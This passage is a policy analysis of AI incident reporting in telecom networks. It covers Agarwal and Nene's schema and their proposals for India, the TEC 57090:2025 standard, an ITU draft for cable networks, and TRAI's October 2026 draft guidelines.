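ETSI, the European telecom standards body, adopted the OECD's 29 criteria and added a version number for the format. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) lists "incident" twice among the severity values and omits "disaster", which looks like a copying mistake. The machine-readable version also lacks several commas, so software could not load it as printed. A companion document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), describes a decentralised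 system in which organisations keep their own records and publish where to find them. That would suit a telecom regulator that wanted a separate database still connected to the others.

The ISO/IEC standard is at an earlier stage, and ISO's project page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, lists it as under development. Michael Garris, the project's editor, told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that the draft was meant to stay compatible with the OECD framework (*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*). The standard would specify what a report contains, but not when or to whom an organisation must report. BSI's original proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, leaves proving cause and effect to the appropriate authority.

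Most of Agarwal and Nene's schema has a close equivalent in the OECD framework, and none of the schema's 30 fields is specific to telecom. Their taxonomy is more distinctive. In both the OECD and ETSI formats, telecommunications is one option in a list of critical infrastructure. That option doesn't specify whether the fault was in a central switch, a base station or a cloud server, or whether customers lost service or had slow service. Agarwal and Nene's categories for affected system and incident type would record these details.

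The schema and taxonomy would be simplest to use as an extension to the OECD format. Perset and colleagues allow for this, noting that particular contexts may need additional guidelines on, for example, causes and impacts. An operator could then search for incidents where degraded service in access networks was linked to training data, and find the beamforming fault before installing a similar model.

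## From proposal to Indian standard and legal duty

A reporting format has little effect if operators can ignore it. In their legal article, Agarwal and Nene ask who should have to report AI failures in telecom networks, with India as their case study. India has over a billion telecom subscribers and one of the world's fastest 5G rollouts. It has no general AI law, so they look for a duty to report in its existing laws.

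### What counts as a telecommunications AI incident

Their definition covers any event or malfunction in the deployment or operation of AI within a telecom network or service that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
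- harm to people, property or the environment

The full definition covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. The third outcome is unusual because it requires no harm, so a biased model could be an incident before any customer notices a difference. The article's introduction gives a shorter definition that omits this outcome and applies only to critical telecom infrastructure, so it probably excludes a customer-service chatbot, which the full definition covers.

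Agarwal and Nene sort incidents into three classes. The first covers failures that breach neither security nor data protection. The twelve examples they give include a model that reboots network equipment at peak hours, one that restores service in the wrong order after an outage, and one that gives some customers worse service because of their handset brand. Elsewhere they mention Bharti Airtel's anti-spam system, which could block legitimate messages.

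The second class is cybersecurity incidents, such as an attacker feeding an intrusion detector inputs designed to fool it. The third is data protection incidents, such as a chatbot disclosing a customer's private details. An event can belong to both. For example, an operator whose hacked chatbot leaked customer records might have to file separate reports under the cybersecurity, data protection and AI rules.

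One of the cybersecurity examples, in which criminals use generative AI to write phishing messages to telecom staff or customers, doesn't fit the definition very well. The AI belongs to the criminals and may run outside the operator's network.

### Where Indian law stops

Agarwal and Nene review the laws that already require companies to report incidents. None clearly covers a case like the beamforming model, which gave a weaker signal to users away from one path.

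| Law | Reportable events | Why the beamforming fault falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In Rules, 2013 | Cybersecurity incidents such as unauthorised access or denial of service | The service keeps running and nobody violates a security policy |
| Telecom Cyber Security Rules, 2024 | Events that pose a real or potential risk to telecom cybersecurity, within six hours | A weak signal is not a security risk |
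| Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure Rules, 2024 | Security incidents affecting designated infrastructure, within six hours | The same reason |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Breaches of personal data | No personal data leaks or disappears |

The rules of CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, also contain a wider term, "cyber incident", which includes events that harm critical services by impairing their availability. Agarwal and Nene concede that this covers a complete network outage caused by AI. They therefore identify a gap in the coverage of partial failures, where service is biased or slowly gets worse without stopping.

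Even that gap may be slightly narrower than Agarwal and Nene suggest. The same definition mentions events that undermine public confidence, and a lawyer could argue that a year of poor service in one district does so. They quote this wording without discussing how broadly it could be read. But the rules' list of incidents that must be reported includes probing of critical systems and unauthorised access, which supports their view that the drafters had attacks in mind.

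More seriously, the article's legal analysis leaves out the quality-of-service standards set by the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). These cover matters such as dropped calls and apply whether the cause is a model or a broken cable. The article argues that service-level agreements were not designed for AI's scale, opacity and autonomy. TRAI's standards would not completely close this gap, because an average over a large area can hide poor service in one district, and a count of dropped calls doesn't show whether a model caused them.

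The government amended the 2024 cybersecurity rules in October 2025. According to PIB's *Department of Telecommunications’ Amendment to Telecommunication Cyber Security (TCS) Rules, 2025* (2025), a government press release, the amendment deals with security weaknesses that arise when banks, online shops and public services rely on telecom identifiers, rather than with AI incident reporting.

India is not unusual in this respect. In *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (2025), Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene compared telecom, cybersecurity, data protection and AI laws in ten countries and found little coordination between them. Most of the laws focus on conventional security and privacy, and telecom regulations in particular take little account of AI.

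### The eight proposals

The main proposal is to widen the rules under India's Telecommunications Act, 2023, so that operators must report high-risk AI incidents. Customers could report voluntarily. The Act also allows regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials of new rules or services. Agarwal and Nene suggest using one to test the reporting system before a full launch.

A designated agency would run a secure repository of incidents, issue guidelines and penalise companies that did not comply. To avoid fragmenting oversight, they want to give the job to an existing body such as TEC or TRAI. The other six proposals are:

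- regular risk assessments of the AI that operators use
- incentives to report, including liability protection for reports made in good faith
- anonymity for the people and companies that report
- a standard schema and a taxonomy specific to telecom
- checks for fairness and robustness in the certification of telecom equipment, which now concentrates on electrical interference, safety and conventional security
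- international cooperation through the ITU

The choice of agency only partly meets the article's own criteria. Agarwal and Nene warn that a government department may lack expertise and face conflicts of interest, and they prefer a specialised technical organisation with some government oversight. TEC has the expertise, but it is part of the Department of Telecommunications, and the government owns BSNL, one of the telecom operators. TRAI is more independent of the government. Agarwal worked at TEC when he wrote the 2024 papers, though the article presents its views as personal.

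Anonymity would also be hard to achieve. India has only four large mobile operators, so a competitor may be able to identify the reporting company from the region, equipment and date. Removing those details would protect the operator but make the record much less useful to engineers. The proposal for controlled access is more promising, since it would let the agency keep the full record and publish a less detailed version.

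### Would operators drown in reports?

If operators had to report everything within the definition, they would probably file a very large number of reports. The twelve examples of non-security incidents include voice recognition errors that frustrate callers and false alerts that raise maintenance costs. Suppose an operator has 100,000 base stations, and each day its AI noticeably worsens service at one in a thousand. That is 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year, about six times the number of reports AIID had collected by May 2026.

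Agarwal and Nene avoid this by making reports compulsory only for "high-risk" incidents. However, they leave that term to be defined by future risk classifications, and the only scale they describe, from low to unacceptable, grades AI systems rather than incidents. If every fault in a high-risk system were reportable, operators would still have far too many reports to file, because a regulator would surely grade a model that controls the radio network as high-risk. If only faults with severe effects were reportable, operators would not have to report most cases of bias and drift, which are the main reason Agarwal and Nene give for a new duty.

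Two kinds of report would work better than one. Operators could report an outage within hours and send a quarterly list of slower problems, such as every district where an AI-managed service stayed well below the network average for a month. The six-hour limit in the 2024 rules suits a cyberattack, but it is hard to say when the six hours would begin for a model that has been drifting for months.

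A quarterly list would depend on good monitoring, and a new ITU standard, Q.4081, could help with that. ITU approved the standard in January 2026. According to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*, it defines how to monitor these systems, including their accuracy over time.

### Penalties and candour

Penalties and liability protection can coexist, since the agency would punish companies for failing to report incidents and protect those that report in good faith. Penalties would also discourage free riding, which Agarwal and Nene list as a barrier to reporting. Without penalties, a company could learn from its competitors' reports and file none of its own.

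The proposed penalties could discourage honest reports of faults discovered late. If an operator finds that one of its models has been serving a district badly for a year, an honest report would also reveal a year of inadequate monitoring. The penalties cover failures of incident "management" as well as failures to report, so the operator could be giving the agency evidence against itself. Its lawyers would probably advise a short, vague report that would satisfy the duty but not help other operators learn from the fault.

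The article does not specify which claims the liability protection would block. If it covered only customers' lawsuits, the operator would still fear penalties from the agency. If it covered everything, customers who had paid for a year of poor service might lose their claim to compensation. It would be sensible to bar the contents of a promptly filed report from use in penalty proceedings, while leaving customers free to sue on other evidence.

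It would also help to separate the body that collects reports from the body that imposes penalties. In the United States, NASA runs the confidential reporting system for aviation instead of the aviation regulator. Agarwal and Nene name confidential reporting to a trusted agency as a model for future work, but in their current plan the same agency receives reports and imposes penalties.

### TEC 57090:2025

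Before the article was published, TEC was already turning the idea of a common format into an Indian standard. Grover (2025), in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you*, published in the newspaper *Mint* on 11 June 2025, described a draft in which TEC asked companies, developers and public institutions to report events such as telecom outages, power grid failures, security breaches and AI mismanagement.

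The draft has a lot in common with the 2024 schema paper. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists five details that a report would have to include: the AI application, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm. All five are fields in Agarwal and Nene's schema. "Security breach" and "AI mismanagement" are also incident types in their taxonomy.

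TEC had released the finished standard by 24 December 2025, when Bansal (2025) reported on it in *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*. The government then notified the standard under the Telecommunications Act. The notification, dated 17 April, took effect when it was published in the Gazette of India (2026) a week later. It gives the standard's title as *Schema and Taxonomy of an AI Incident Database in Telecommunications and Critical Digital Infrastructure*, nearly the same title as the 2024 paper.

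The standard probably grew out of the paper, given their resemblance and Agarwal's post at TEC. But the notification names no author, only the official who signed it, so there is no good basis for crediting Agarwal with drafting the standard.

Notification gives the standard official status without obliging anyone to report. The Gazette of India lists it as a standard for telecommunication equipment, an odd category for a database format. The notification does not require operators to keep records of AI incidents, and it names no body to receive them. Someone setting up a database could follow the standard, but no database is known to use it yet.

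### A version for cable networks

India's Ministry of Communications submitted a related proposal to the ITU on 22 September 2025, under the working name J.AIID-IBC (ITU, *Proposal for a new work item*, 2025). If the ITU approves it, it will become a recommendation, the ITU's term for a technical standard. These standards are voluntary unless a country makes them compulsory.

The project page for ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* lists Agarwal as one of three editors. The draft covers AI failures in cable infrastructure and customers' devices, including poorer service quality, bias, accessibility gaps and weaknesses in the systems that restrict access to paid content. According to the page, the draft will be compatible with the OECD's and ISO/IEC's work on incident reporting, which would let people combine cable records with those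 from other sectors.

The draft usefully covers degraded service and bias, but it applies only to cable networks, which excludes the mobile beamforming case. This is probably because India submitted the proposal to Study Group 21, which handles multimedia and cable television and has Agarwal among its vice-chairs. A version for mobile networks might need a different group.

The original target date for the draft, J.AIID-IBC, was July 2026. India proposed a revision on 20 June, and the study group met in Geneva the following month. According to ITU (2026), the group sent 46 other draft recommendations forward under the procedure planned for J.AIID-IBC. It gave J.AIID-IBC a new baseline text and put it on the agenda of a one-hour online meeting on 23 October. A working party that can move drafts forward meets on 17 December 2026, but J.AIID-IBC is not among the drafts named for approval there.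 The full group next meets in April 2027.

### Plans for a national database

Grover reported in June 2025 that the Indian government sought a database of AI incidents to understand the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure. Digital Watch described a plan for a central database, with TEC focusing first on telecom and digital infrastructure.

In 2025, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras proposed their own framework in a report, *AI Incident Reporting*, which includes a dedicated authority for the database. Agarwal and Nene would rather give the task to an existing telecom body, which is probably quicker because TEC and TRAI already deal with operators. But a dedicated authority that covered several sectors would keep reports of related failures in one place.

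### Reporting duties outside India

In 2024, Agarwal and Nene could fairly complain that AI incident reporting was voluntary. Several governments have since introduced reporting duties, but these would not cover most of the failures that worry Agarwal and Nene.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. For critical infrastructure, a disruption must be "serious and irreversible" to count. Agarwal and Nene object that this threshold excludes drift, biased service and widespread but non-critical performance problems. Read literally, it might also exclude a nationwide outage that engineers repaired within a day, because the disruption was reversible.

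The Act's other reporting triggers include death, serious harm to health and violations of EU law on fundamental rights. The last could apply to the beamforming case. If the model gave worse service to a group that discrimination law protects, the operator's supplier might have to report it. That would be difficult to prove, though, and living in a rural area or off a particular path would not usually be enough to qualify for protection.

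California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower still. They apply to companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models and require them to report critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, for example, these include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Neither law would require an operator to report that its beamforming model favoured one path.

### TRAI's draft of October 2026

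TRAI made the proposal closest to the article's main one. It published its *Draft Guidelines on the Responsible Use of AI in the Telecommunication Systems* on 30 October 2026 (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026). The draft would require operators to report critical- and high-severity incidents (EconoTimes, *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities*, 2026), but had yet to specify how quickly (Free Press Journal, *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*). TRAI asked for comments by 27 November.

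Operators would also be responsible for AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). In a case like the beamforming one, the model may well come from an equipment maker. The operator would be responsible even if the vendor had chosen the training data, so it would have a reason to demand details of that data before installing the model.

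CERT-In issued its own AI guidelines a few days later, but they concern security audits. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out that the guidelines state no legal basis and no consequence for ignoring them.

TRAI's threshold may still be too high for bias and drift. If its severity levels resembled those in the 2024 taxonomy, the beamforming fault and a regional outage would probably both count as moderate, so operators would not have to report either. TRAI could avoid this by including duration and the number of affected customers in its definition of high severity. It could also require operators to report using TEC 57090:2025, which would give the standard the legal force it now lacks.
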